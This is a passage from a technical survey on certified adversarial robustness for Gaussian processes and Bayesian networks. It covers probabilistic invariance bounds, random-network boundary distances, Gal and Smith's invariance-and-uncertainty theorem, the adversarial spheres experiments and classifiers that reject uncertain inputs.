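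They used this rule to certify a network that predicts forces in eight molecular datasets. Within the certified range, the guaranteed limits on how much an attack could change the predictions were 2 to 13 times smaller than the network's average error. But that range was tiny, because smoothing can only certify perturbations of about the same scale as the noise, and the noise had a standard deviation of one femtometre, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the length of a chemical bond.

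## Guarantees that a Gaussian process's prediction survives small perturbations

An invariant kernel gives every member of an orbit the same prediction, but most small perturbations move an input out of its orbit. Covering these perturbations requires a guarantee that the output stays nearly constant throughout a small region around the input. Cardelli and colleagues call this property probabilistic invariance. Unlike transformation invariance, it involves no group and allows the output to change slightly. It holds only with a certain probability, because a Gaussian process is a distribution over functions.

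### Probabilistic invariance

Let x* be a test input and R a region around it, such as all images that differ from x* by at most 0.1 in each pixel. Let f be a random function from the posterior. The process is δ-invariant on R with probability 1 − ε if

P(some x′ in R has |f(x′) − f(x*)| > δ) ≤ ε.

Probabilistic safety is a one-sided version that counts only the cases where f falls by more than δ. If f is the score of the correct class, an attacker gains nothing by raising it, so the one-sided version is enough.

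The relevant probability is that of a single function changing too much *somewhere* in R, which can be far higher than the probability that it does so at any one point. Cardelli and colleagues give an example with ten inputs whose values are independent, each staying below a safety threshold with probability 0.85. The probability that all ten stay below it is 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.197. If the ten values were perfectly correlated, it would be 0.85. Values at neighbouring inputs of a Gaussian process are usually partly correlated, and the kernel determines how strongly.

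With the squared exponential kernel and a lengthscale of 1, the prior standard deviation of f(x) − f(x′) is √(2 − 2k(x, x′)). This is about 0.10 when the inputs are 0.1 apart, 0.89 when they are 1 apart, and 1.41 when f(x) and f(x′) are uncorrelated. A function from this prior therefore changes little over a distance of 0.1, but its values at inputs 1 apart are much less correlated.

### Deriving the bound

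R contains infinitely many points, so we cannot multiply probabilities as in the example. Most Gaussian processes have no exact formula for the distribution of their largest value over a region. Cardelli and colleagues therefore derive an upper bound in four steps.

First, define the difference process g(x) = f(x*) − f(x), which is how far the function falls between x* and x. Differences of jointly normal variables are normal, so g is also a Gaussian process. Writing m and k for the posterior mean and covariance, we have

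mean of g(x) = m(x*) − m(x)

variance of g(x) = k(x*, x*) + k(x, x) − 2k(x*, x).

The function falls by more than δ somewhere in R exactly when the largest value of g on R exceeds δ.

The second step is to separate the mean from the randomness. Let A be the largest fall in the posterior mean within R, and let ĝ be g with its mean subtracted. If g exceeds δ at some point, ĝ must exceed δ − A there.

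Third, bound the expected largest value of ĝ. The expected maximum of N independent normal variables with standard deviation s is at most s√(2 ln N), so it depends on how many effectively different points R contains. Dudley's entropy integral extends this idea to infinitely many correlated points. It measures the distance between two inputs by the standard deviation of f(x₁) − f(x₂). Let N(z) be the number of balls of radius z, in this distance, that it takes to cover R, and let s now be the largest such distance within R. Then the expected largest value of ĝ is at most

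B = 12 ∫ √(ln N(z)) dz, with z running from 0 to s/2.

For a cube of side a in m dimensions, N(z) is at most (√m · La/z + 1)ᵐ, where L is a constant such that the new distance never exceeds L times the Euclidean distance.

Fourth, apply the Borell-TIS inequality. The largest value of a zero-mean Gaussian process exceeds its own expectation by more than η with probability at most exp(−η²/2ξ), where ξ is the largest variance at any single point. Putting the steps together gives

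P(f falls by more than δ somewhere in R) ≤ exp(−η²/(2ξ)), with η = δ − A − B.

The right-hand column of this table gives the values for the prior with lengthscale 1, when R is the set of points on the line within 0.1 of x*.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | The fall we are willing to tolerate | Our choice |
| A | Largest fall in the mean within R | 0 |
| B | Dudley's bound on the expected largest random fall | 1.62 |
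| η | What remains of δ after subtracting A and B | δ − 1.62 |
| ξ | Largest variance of the difference within R | 0.010 |

The bound gives no information when η ≤ 0, because the Borell-TIS inequality does not apply. In the example, η ≤ 0 for every δ up to 1.62. Above that, the bound drops quickly, to 0.19 at δ = 1.8 and 0.0006 at δ = 2.

For two-sided invariance of a single output, we take A as the largest change in the mean in either direction and double the bound. With n outputs, δ is the total change allowed. The method gives each output an equal share of it and adds up the n bounds.

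The example also shows how loose the bound can be. Over a distance of 0.1, a function from this prior is nearly a straight line whose slope has a standard normal distribution. The expected largest fall is therefore about 0.08, roughly a twentieth of Dudley's bound. A fall of more than 0.2 has a probability of about 5%, but the bound gives no information about a fall of that size. B is inversely proportional to the lengthscale, so with a lengthscale of 10 it would be only 0.16. But B also grows with the number of dimensions, and is about 16 for a ten-dimensional cube with the same side length and a lengthscale of 1.

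### Computing the bound and testing it

Calculating A requires finding the lowest value of the posterior mean in R, and the mean can have many local minima. Cardelli and colleagues replace the kernel with straight-line bounds. The squared exponential kernel is exp(−q), where q is half the squared distance to a training input when the lengthscale is 1. Over a limited range of q, a tangent to this curve lies below it and a chord lies above it. The posterior mean is a weighted sum of kernel values, so using the tangent where a weight is positive and the chord where it is negative gives a function that never exceeds the mean in R. That function is quadratic in x, and its minimum over a cube is easy to find exactly.

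For instance, after the single observation f(1) = 1, the posterior mean at x is exp(−(x − 1)²/2). Between x = −0.1 and x = 0.1, its lowest value is 0.5461. The tangent gives a lower bound of 0.5432. Splitting the interval in half and repeating the calculation raises the bound to 0.5453.

Cardelli and colleagues first tested the method on a regression problem with two inputs and 128 training points, whose labels followed a noisy quadratic function. The posterior mean was nearly flat at the origin, while at (3, 3) it changed quickly and the variance was high. For regions extending 0.1 in each direction, the bounds were consistently higher at (3, 3), as expected. To check the bounds, they drew 10,000 functions from the posterior and evaluated each at 2,025 grid points. This gives an underestimate, because it can miss a drop in a function between grid points. The gap between the estimate and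 the bound was larger at (3, 3) than at the origin, since high variance loosens the bound.

They then applied the method to MNIST, using the Gaussian process that corresponds to an infinitely wide, fully connected network. Its accuracy ranged from 77% with 100 training images to 95% with 2,000. The computation needed to refine the bounds can grow exponentially with the number of pixels, so they let the attacker alter only one small patch at a time. They chose the patches with SIFT, a standard algorithm for finding distinctive spots in an image.

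With 1,000 training images and two hidden layers, most of the 14 patches had similar bounds when each pixel could change by 0.05. When the limit rose to 0.15, the bounds for some patches almost doubled, while others hardly changed. The ranking of the patches by bound also changed, so a patch that looks robust to a weak attack may not be robust to a stronger one. A patch's distinctiveness according to SIFT had no clear relation to its robustness.

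Another experiment by Cardelli and colleagues concerned defences that reject inputs with high posterior variance. For one patch in each of three images, they found the highest variance an attacker could cause by changing pixels by up to 0.15, and divided it by the variance at the original image. A high ratio means that the model is much less certain about some altered images than about the original. The ratio rose steadily as the training set grew from 100 to 2,000 images, but fell rapidly and then levelled off as the number of layers rose from 1 to 10.

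The variance therefore became a better warning sign with more data and a worse one with more depth. Three patches are little evidence for a general rule. The ratio also describes only the altered image with the highest variance, whereas an attacker would prefer an image that changes the prediction without raising the variance.

### Guarantees on the averaged decision

A Gaussian process classifier normally averages over its posterior, and this average can be stable even if individual functions are not. In the earlier example, the prior's mean is zero everywhere, so it does not change, although functions drawn from the prior typically change by 0.89 over a distance of 1.

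Patane, Blaas and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes*, certify the averaged decision, which they define as robust if it stays the same for every input in R. This is the guarantee that matters against an attacker if the deployed system outputs the average. A guarantee on sampled functions limits how much the true function is likely to vary near x*, if the prior is right, because the true function can then be treated as another draw from the posterior.

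For two classes, the averaged probability of the first class is

π(x) = E[σ(f(x))],

where σ is a function that turns any score into a probability between 0 and 1, and f(x) is normal with mean m(x) and variance v(x). The decision is safe if π(x) stays on the same side of 0.5 throughout R. When σ is symmetric, which is the usual choice, π(x) is above 0.5 exactly when m(x) is positive, so the mean alone settles the decision. The confidence also depends on the variance. If σ is the normal distribution function, a mean of 1 gives a probability of 0.83 when the variance is 0.1 but only 0.62 when it is 10.

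An earlier version for classification only, *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* (2019), shows how to turn bounds on the mean and variance into bounds on π. It divides the possible scores into intervals and bounds the probability that f(x) lands in each one. To find the highest possible probability for an interval, it sets the mean as close to the interval's midpoint as the bounds on the mean allow. If the mean is then inside the interval, the smallest allowed variance gives the highest probability. Each step has a formula, so no numerical search is needed.

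The resulting bounds are loose when R is large, because the mean and variance may reach their extremes at different points. Branch and bound tightens them. To find the lowest value of π in R, the algorithm keeps a list of subregions and repeats the following steps:

1. Pick the subregion with the lowest lower bound, since the minimum is most likely to be there.
2. Recalculate its lower bound with the formulas.
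3. Evaluate π at some points inside it. The true minimum cannot be higher than any of these values.
4. If the lower and upper bounds are still too far apart, split the subregion in two and add both halves to the list.

A small example shows why splitting helps. Suppose the training data are a label of 1 at x = 1 and a label of −1 at x = −1, with no noise. The posterior mean is

m(x) = [k(x, 1) − k(x, −1)] / [1 − k(1, −1)].

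We want to show that m(x) is positive for every x from 0.1 to 2.2. To keep the arithmetic short, we bound the two covariances separately. The lowest value of k(x, 1) is 0.487, at x = 2.2, and the highest value of k(x, −1) is 0.546, at x = 0.1. Dividing their difference by 0.865 gives a lower bound on m(x) of −0.07, which is too low to show that m(x) is positive.

We now split the region at 1.15. In the left half, k(x, 1) is at least 0.667 and k(x, −1) is at most 0.546, so m(x) is at least 0.14. In the right half, the corresponding bounds are 0.487 and 0.099, so m(x) is at least 0.45. The mean is positive throughout the region, so no perturbation within it changes the averaged decision.

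The algorithm reaches any error tolerance above zero after finitely many splits, but the number of splits can grow exponentially with the dimension. Halving every side of a 784-dimensional cube once creates 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces, or about 10²³⁶. The method can work on whole images only if the first bounds are already nearly good enough or few pixels matter.

*Adversarial vulnerability bounds for Gaussian process classification* (2022) gives a guarantee that covers the entire input domain, not just the neighbourhood of one test input. The guarantee limits an attacker's ability to turn a confident classification into a confident misclassification.

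### A bound from the nearest opposite example

Maeshima and Otsuka (2024), in *Robustness Bounds on the Successful Adversarial Examples*, look for a bound that is easier to calculate. Their classifier draws one value from the posterior at the altered input x and uses its sign as the label. Let x₁ be a training input with label +1, and let x₂ be the closest training input with label −1, as measured by the kernel. They bound the probability that x, a perturbed version of x₁, gets the label −1:

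P(label is −1) < Φ(−μ/σ).

Here σ² is the posterior variance at x given only x₁ and x₂, and

μ = [k(x₁, x) − k(x₂, x)] / [k(x₁, x₁) − k(x₁, x₂)] − ε.

The bound uses the perturbation most similar to x₂ among those with the same covariance with x₁. The theorem requires k(x, x) to be the same for every input and μ to be positive.

When the kernel is fixed, the variance computed from only two training points is an upper bound, since further data can only reduce it. If the mean is positive, lower variance also makes a negative draw less likely. But other training points can raise or lower the mean, so Maeshima and Otsuka assume that the mean from the full dataset is positive and lies within ε of the mean from these two points. They do not derive a value for ε.

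For example, if x₁ is at 1 and x₂ is at −1, with a lengthscale of 1 and ε = 0, moving x₁ to 0.5 gives μ = 0.65 and σ = 0.42, so the attack succeeds with probability at most 6.3%. If x₂ were at −3 instead, the bound would be 3.1%. Moving x₂ even further away would hardly lower the bound, because most of the 3.1% comes from the model's uncertainty half a unit away from x₁.

This bound applies to one altered input at a time, so it has the weakness shown in the 0.85¹⁰ example. If the classifier draws a fresh value for each query, an attacker with a 6.3% chance per attempt succeeds at least once in ten attempts 48% of the time. Maeshima and Otsuka's claim that no attack can exceed the bound therefore holds only for a single attempt.

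They tested the bound on ten classes of ImageNet, taking two classes at a time and 500 images from each. Each image had 150,528 pixel values. The attack moved each image an l2 distance of 10 towards the nearest image of the other class. They set ε to 0 and compared the bound with the probability from the full Gaussian process. Across six settings of the squared exponential kernel, the bound held for between 98.98% and 99.99% of the images.

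The exceptions had an average distance of between 19 and 51 to the nearest image of the other class, depending on the kernel, compared with 90 for all images. The assumption therefore tends to fail near the other class, where an attacker has the best chance of success.

For the closest pair of images, the bound's average value ranged from 0.12 to 0.39, depending on the kernel. It was lower when the kernel had a smaller overall variance and when the covariance decreased more slowly with distance. Maeshima and Otsuka suggest, but did not test, that changing a neural network's activation function could similarly improve its robustness, because the activation function determines the kernel at infinite width.

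### How far random networks are from their decision boundary

The same tools also apply to untrained networks. A very wide network with random weights is approximately a Gaussian process with mean zero, so the distance from an input to the network's decision boundary is approximately the distance to the nearest point where a random function drawn from that process is zero. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, proved that this distance is, with high probability, at least about the norm of the input divided by √n, where n is the number of input dimensions.

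The theorem makes two assumptions about the kernel. For some constants C and M, and for all inputs x and y,

√k(x, x) ≥ C‖x‖

standard deviation of f(x) − f(y) ≤ MC‖x − y‖,

with both norms Euclidean. The first condition makes the output at x typically at least as large as C‖x‖. The second limits how quickly the output can change. Together, they suggest that it takes a distance of about ‖x‖/M to bring the output to zero.

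This is roughly true if the direction of travel is fixed before the weights are drawn. With M = 1, there is at least a 90% chance that the first 6% of a distance ‖x‖ in such a direction contains no boundary. An attacker instead chooses the best of all directions after seeing the network. To cover that case, De Palma and colleagues bound the largest change over a whole ball using Dudley's theorem and the Borell-TIS inequality, as Cardelli and colleagues did. They work with the l1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels, and then convert the result to other norms. For an input whose entries are about 1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, they get:

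| Norm | Size of the input | Minimum distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| l1 | n | √n |
| l2 | √n | 1 |
| l∞ | 1 | 1/√n |

The ratio is 1/√n in every row. Daniely and Mehalel later proved that perturbations of this relative size are enough to change the prediction of random convolutional networks. De Palma and colleagues compare their result with earlier upper bounds based on high-dimensional geometry, which also scale as 1/√n.

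The theorem guarantees robustness but still allows invisible attacks. For a 784-pixel digit, 1/√n is 3.6%, and for the 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph it is 0.26%. The constants make the guarantee much weaker than these percentages suggest. With 784 pixels all equal to 1 and M = 1, the radius certified with 90% probability is 0.027 in the l1 norm, the same as changing one pixel by 0.027. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that the constants are not sharp, so the result is more useful for showing how the radius scales with n than as a certificate.

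The theorem covers convolutional and fully connected layers, skip connections and pooling, in the limit of infinite width. The bound does not depend on the variances of the weights and biases, but it does depend on the architecture through M. M² is the number of pixels in the input divided by the number of positions left just before the network flattens its features into a list. M is 1 without pooling. Global pooling leaves one position, so for a 28 × 28 image M is 28 and the guaranteed distance is 28 times smaller than without pooling. This weaker guarantee is consistent with the white-dot and black-dot example, where shift invariance reduced the gap between the classes by a factor of √d, but it does not prove that the boundary is closer.

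De Palma and colleagues checked the scaling by attacking untrained residual networks without global pooling. For each input size, they attacked 200 random networks at 10 random inputs each. The median distance to the nearest adversarial example followed the predicted scaling in all three norms for n above roughly 100. Such attacks can miss the nearest adversarial example, so they may overestimate the distance.

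The theorem does not cover trained networks, and training a network on two nearly identical inputs with different labels can make the theorem's conclusion false. De Palma and colleagues therefore trained the same type of network on two binary tasks, separating odd from even digits in MNIST and two arbitrary groups of five classes in CIFAR-10. One CIFAR-10 group included airplanes and frogs, and the other included cats and trucks. All the networks reached more than 98% accuracy on the training data.

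On MNIST, training barely changed the distance from real digits to the boundary, but it reduced the distance for images of random pixels. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the distance for both real and random images by about a factor of three. De Palma and colleagues suggest that digits on a plain black background are easier to keep far from a boundary than photographs with varied backgrounds and viewpoints. The CIFAR-10 networks also overfitted, with training accuracy 16.3 percentage points above test accuracy, so they may have relied on noise-like patterns, but the experiment did not separate this explanation from the first.

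The guarantee does carry over to Bayesian training if the true labelling function is itself a random draw from the network's prior. Suppose we label the training inputs with this function, calculate the posterior and draw one function from it. Averaged over the random choice of labelling function, the drawn function has the same distribution as a draw from the prior, so the same bound on the distance to its decision boundary holds.

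This argument applies to a single posterior sample, not to the averaged classifier that Patane and colleagues certify. It requires the real labels to look like the output of a random network. De Palma and colleagues conjecture that any extension to networks trained by gradient descent will need a similar condition on the labels.

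## The argument that invariance and uncertainty together rule out adversarial examples

Most guarantees for Gaussian processes cover a stated region around one input. Gal and Smith's theorem on invariance and uncertainty covers every possible input, however far from the data. The proof takes only a few lines, so the theorem's value depends on whether real models can meet its conditions.

### The premises and the proof

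The theorem concerns a classifier with two classes, 0 and 1, whose output p(x) is the probability of class 1. A prediction is confident if p(x) is below a threshold τ or above 1 − τ. Gal and Smith suggest τ = 0.1, so a confident prediction is one below 0.1 or above 0.9, and anything in between counts as "don't know". The premises are:

1. No training input has both labels.
2. The model is invariant to every transformation that preserves the labels.
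3. The model fits the training data exactly. It outputs 1 on every training input of class 1 and 0 on every training input of class 0. Because of the invariance, it does the same on all their transformed versions.
4. The output p(x) is continuous. Around each of the points in premise 3 there is therefore a ball in which the prediction stays confident.
5. Outside these balls, the model's epistemic uncertainty is above a threshold.

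The measure of epistemic uncertainty is the mutual information between the network's weights and the label, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions. If a two-class prediction gives one class probability p, its entropy is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and highest, at 1 bit, when p is 0.5. Suppose we sample ten networks from the posterior. If nine output 1 and one outputs 0, the average is 0.9, which has an entropy of 0.47 bits. Each network's prediction has zero entropy, so all 0.47 bits are epistemic. If all ten output 0.9, the average is the same, but the mutual information is zero because every network makes the same prediction. The threshold in premise 5 is the entropy of a prediction of τ, which is also 0.47 bits when τ = 0.1.

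The proof has two cases. If an input lies in a ball, the prediction is confident and matches the label at the ball's centre. If it lies outside all the balls, the mutual information is above 0.47 bits. The entropy of the averaged prediction p is at least as large as the mutual information, so p must be between 0.1 and 0.9, which counts as "don't know". The model is therefore confident only near the points it fits, and its confident predictions there have the right label.

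Without premise 5, the model could be confidently wrong outside the balls. Without the invariance, the balls would surround only the original training inputs. The model would still have no adversarial examples, but it would return "don't know" for almost every new input. Invariance is in the theorem to provide coverage, the share of valid inputs that get a confident prediction. Full coverage also requires the training set to include at least one member of every orbit.

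### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, introduced a dataset of points on two concentric spheres with radii of 1 and 1.3, usually in 500 dimensions. They trained an ordinary network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then attacked it using projected gradient descent, keeping each point on its own sphere so that its true label could not change.

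The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The network also confidently classified some points more than 2 units from the origin as being on the inner sphere.

A simpler model shows how a classifier can pass such a large test and still be fragile. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

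α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

where z is a rotated copy of the input and a sum above 1 means "outer sphere". This network is right everywhere exactly when every coefficient is between 1/1.3² = 0.59 and 1. Suppose instead that half the coefficients are 1.1 and half are 0.5, so that all of them are wrong. For a random inner point, the sum is about 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.02. An error is ten standard deviations away, and no realistic test set would contain one. But an inner point lying on an axis with coefficient 1.1 has a sum of 1.1, so the network misclassifies it. An attacker starting from a typical inner point has to move only about 0.36 along the sphere to reach an error. When Gilmer and colleagues trained this network on a million points, most of its coefficients were outside the correct range, yet it made no errors on 20 million random points.

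Rotation invariance rules out such errors by forcing all the coefficients to be equal.

But the invariance has to be nearly perfect. Gilmer and colleagues proved that for any model that misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n in n dimensions, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In 500 dimensions, this limit is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for a rate of one in ten million. Both are smaller than the 0.3 gap between the spheres.

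Gal and Smith compare idealised versions of four models on this dataset:

| Model | Confident errors on the spheres | Coverage | Confident labels for garbage off the spheres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | Yes | Nearly full | Yes |
| Rotation-invariant network | No | Full | Possible |
| Bayesian network, no invariance | No | Almost none | No |
| Rotation-invariant Bayesian network | No | Full | No |

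The third model has almost no coverage because random points in 500 dimensions are far apart. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) notes that two random points on a sphere of radius r are typically about r√2 apart, which is 1.41 on the inner sphere. A ball of radius 0.3 around an inner training point already touches the outer sphere. Even 50 million balls of that size would cover less than one part in 10²⁵⁰ of the inner sphere.

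Training the second model on a third class, "don't know", would not fix it. Gal and Smith point out that this class would have to include every radius other than 1 and 1.3, so no finite training set could cover it.

We can build the fourth model with a Gaussian process. As in Ginsbourger and colleagues' rotation-invariant kernel, we use only each point's distance from the origin, and apply the squared exponential kernel to that distance. The training data are one inner point with the value −1 and one outer point with the value 1, without noise. The probability that a function drawn from the posterior is positive, which means "outer sphere", is:

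| Distance from the origin | Lengthscale 0.1 | Lengthscale 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.15 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

With a lengthscale of 0.1, the model behaves as the theorem describes. It is confident only at distances of about 0.93 to 1.07 and 1.23 to 1.37, so it covers all of both spheres and rejects everything else. With a lengthscale of 1, it has the same invariance and fits the same data, but its uncertainty rises so slowly that it confidently labels a point at distance 3.

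Bekasov and Murray (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, tested the Bayesian part of the argument on 1,000 training points in 500 dimensions. Their model was a logistic regression on the squared coordinates, which also has an ellipsoid as its decision boundary. They compared a single best fit with a near-exact sample from the posterior. They also tried a prior that favours similar weights, and therefore a spherical boundary.

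| Method | Average probability of the right label on new points | Highest probability of a wrong label under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Single best fit | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Posterior sample, standard prior | 0.976 | 0.558 |
| Posterior sample, symmetric prior | 1.000 | 0.341 |

Averaging over the posterior removed the confident errors but slightly lowered confidence, which the symmetric prior restored. With the standard prior, coverage did not collapse, unlike in the third idealised model, probably because an ellipsoidal boundary is already a strong restriction. Averaging over models fitted to random resamples of the data barely helped, as the attack still reached 0.961. So some forms of disagreement between models do not measure uncertainty adequately.

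These attacks stayed on the spheres, so they did not test for garbage inputs. Along any fixed direction, the score of each sampled model is linear in the squared distance from the origin. A model that is confidently right at distances 1 and 1.3 is therefore even more confident at distance 2. Near-exact inference does not give this model the uncertainty that premise 5 requires.

### Adversarial examples on and off the data manifold

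The data manifold is the set of inputs that the data distribution can produce, such as the two spheres. Anh Nguyen and colleagues hypothesized that adversarial examples lie where the data distribution has low density. Yingzhen Li supported this hypothesis in 2018 by using a model of the image density to detect attacks on MNIST. The errors that Gilmer and colleagues found seem to contradict it, since they lay on the spheres, where every point has the same density.

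Gal and Smith reconcile the two results by attributing errors on the manifold to the model lacking an invariance of the data, and errors off the manifold to its confidence about inputs unlike any it has seen. A model with the right invariances can have adversarial examples only off the manifold, where a density model or a good measure of uncertainty can detect them. This explanation assumes that Li's model had captured the relevant invariances of MNIST.

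It is unclear how closely the spheres resemble real images. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the data but lay at an average distance of 6.59 from the data. The errors of a real convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% lay at an average distance of only 1.3. High-dimensional geometry therefore does not force errors on MNIST to be as close as they are, and a network could become more robust without becoming more accurate. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) found that vulnerability increases with the number of dimensions, but that real data violate key assumptions of the geometric explanations.

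### How strong the premises are

Continuity guarantees a ball around each fitted point, but the ball can be arbitrarily small. Balls of opposite classes cannot overlap, because p cannot be above 0.9 and below 0.1 at once, but the proof sets no minimum distance between them.

Suppose the inputs are numbers, with a training example of class 0 at 0 and one of class 1 at 0.01, and p rises linearly from 0 to 1 between them. It is below 0.1 for inputs under 0.001 and above 0.9 for inputs over 0.009, so moving an input by 0.01 can turn one confident prediction into the opposite one. This change is adversarial under Gal and Smith's definition, even though both predictions match the training labels. The proof rules out confident predictions that contradict the label at the centre of their ball, but not every small change that flips a confident prediction. It also does not establish whether the true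 label changes inside a ball.

A limit on the slope of p would fix the problem with distances. If p changes by at most L per unit of distance, every ball can have a radius of at least τ/L, and confident regions of opposite classes are at least (1 − 2τ)/L apart. With τ = 0.1 and L = 4, these distances are 0.025 and 0.2. The model would then be robust to small enough norm-bounded perturbations, in the sense that they could turn a confident prediction into "don't know" but not into the opposite label. Gal and Smith mention the relation between such limits and uncertainty as an open question.

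Premise 5 also needs a small correction, because no continuous model that fits both classes can meet it as written. It requires the uncertainty to be strictly above 0.47 bits everywhere outside the balls, including on their surfaces. But if p is above 0.9 inside a ball, continuity makes it at least 0.9 on the surface, so the entropy there is at most 0.47 bits. The proof still works if we only require p to be between 0.1 and 0.9 inclusive outside the balls. That amounts to assuming that the model is not confident there, which is half of what the theorem is meant to prove.

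The invariance premise is also stronger than it looks, because it covers *all* transformations that preserve the labels. One such transformation turns a particular person's 7 into someone else's and leaves every other image unchanged. With transformations like this included, a single 7 can be turned into every other 7, so the premise amounts to assuming that the model classifies every valid image correctly. An engineer can build in invariance to shifts and small rotations, but these do not turn one person's handwriting into another's. The spheres are a special case, because rotations connect all the points in a class.

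Gal and Smith concede that the invariances of real data are very difficult to specify, but argue that one can measure coverage without listing any transformations. Their approximate Bayesian network classified over 99% of MNIST test images correctly, and they take this as evidence that existing architectures capture enough of the right invariances.

They support this reply with an argument about error rates. Suppose the data are unambiguous and the model has zero expected error, so that f(x) is the true label for almost every x. If a transformation T preserves the label, x and T(x) have the same true label. The model must then give both inputs that label, so f(T(x)) = f(x) almost everywhere. A perfect classifier is therefore invariant to every label-preserving transformation, even if no one designed it to be.

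But the argument requires the error to be exactly zero. Gilmer and colleagues' network had an error rate too low to measure with 20 million samples, yet it was not rotation invariant, and an attacker could find inputs it misclassified. A test accuracy of 99% is good evidence of average-case invariance but weak evidence about the worst case.

Gal and Smith also say that they have not proved that an idealised model exists. The Gaussian process above shows that a model with the intended behaviour exists for the spheres, but it does not show this for photographs. Ordinary image classifiers seem far from meeting premise 5. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) argue that the set of all inputs a network confidently assigns to a class fills so much of the input space that every image is close to the set for every class. In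 the theorem, by contrast, the confident regions are only small balls around valid inputs.

### Which models become uncertain away from the data

Whether a Bayesian model meets premise 5 depends on its prior. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) explains why the squared exponential kernel works well. Its prior variance is the same everywhere, and the data reduce it only near the training inputs. The posterior variance is therefore roughly a constant minus an estimate of the data density.

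The explanation fails for infinitely wide networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. Their prior variance depends on the input, and their covariance does not correspond to a distance between inputs. D'Angelo and Henning did exact inference with such a network on pairs of MNIST digits. Its uncertainty was much higher for one real test digit than for one image of clothing. Gal and Smith had cited experiments in which deep ReLU networks became uncertain away from the data, so the behaviour may vary between problems, but exact Bayesian inference does not guarantee this uncertainty.

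A suitable choice of activation can help. Networks with cosine activations have a kernel close to the squared exponential at infinite width, and D'Angelo and Henning found that the networks' uncertainty behaved as expected for that kernel on simple two-dimensional data. Finite networks with near-exact inference behaved similarly. D'Angelo and Henning warn that the link between variance and density probably becomes much weaker in high dimensions.

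The two conditions of the theorem can also conflict. A periodic kernel with period P satisfies k(x + P, x′) = k(x, x′), so it is invariant to shifts by P. On data with a periodic pattern, D'Angelo and Henning found that such a kernel had a test error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the squared exponential, but its uncertainty did not increase away from the data. After observing the function at x, the model is just as certain at x + 1000P as at x.

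As with the differential-equation constraint, this confidence is justified only if the pattern continues that far, and training data from inside the range cannot show whether it does. A false invariance therefore also makes the model's uncertainty less reliable for detecting its mistakes.

### Trading coverage for rejection

A model can avoid confident errors by rejecting more inputs, but it then also rejects more valid ones. *Playing it Safe* (2019) studies a classifier that rejects any input within a distance γ of the decision boundary. An attacker who can move an input by ε must push it across the boundary and then a further γ to get the wrong label accepted. This is possible only for inputs that start within ε − γ of the boundary. Suppose the classifier labels all natural inputs correctly, their distances from the boundary are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and ε is 0.5:

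| Threshold γ | Natural inputs rejected | Natural inputs open to a successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |

*An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) found the same pattern on real images, with a classifier that returns "don't know" when the nearest training example is too far away in a learned feature space. With a very strict threshold, robust accuracy approached 100%, but so did the share of natural images rejected. Robust accuracy was roughly zero with no threshold. Intermediate thresholds gave good robust accuracy while rejecting few natural images. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves that robustness trades off against ordinary performance no matter which algorithm chooses the inputs to reject.

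Invariance can ease this trade-off. On the inner sphere, a new point is typically 1.41 away from a given training point, so a distance threshold loose enough to accept it would also accept points on the outer sphere. If we first rotate the new point to match the training point as closely as possible, the distance becomes zero, so a strict threshold rejects no valid inputs.

Rejection can also cause harm that the theorem does not account for. An attack that makes a model reject a valid input does not count as adversarial under Gal and Smith's definition. In the Gaussian process with lengthscale 0.1, moving an inner point outwards by slightly more than 0.07 is enough to cause such a rejection. If the model controls a vehicle, repeated "don't know" answers could be as harmful as a wrong one. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) shows that attackers can deliberately raise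 a Bayesian network's uncertainty on ordinary digits.

*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) criticises the usual measure of robustness with rejection because it lets a classifier reject inputs with even infinitesimal changes without penalty. It instead makes the penalty for rejection depend on the size of the change. With a step penalty, for example, rejecting an input counts as an error only if the change is smaller than a set size. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) sets a target for coverage under attack and trains the network to make as few errors as possible on the attacked inputs it accepts. Because of the coverage target, a model cannot score well just by rejecting everything unfamiliar.

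### The experiment on Manifold MNIST

To test their ideas, Gal and Smith needed images whose density under the data distribution they could calculate. They trained a variational autoencoder on MNIST digits, which gave them a network that could turn points in a two-dimensional space into images. They then placed small normal distributions around the points for the digits 0, 1 and 4, drew 5,000 points from the mixture, and converted these into images. They called the resulting dataset Manifold MNIST.

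In a first experiment, they attacked an ordinary convolutional network on these images. As the attack altered the images, their density fell, though the digits still looked much the same. They then trained a Bayesian version of the network with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a near-exact sampling method, and found that its epistemic uncertainty was higher for images of lower density. Both results fit the claim that attacks push images off the manifold, where a good Bayesian model should be uncertain.

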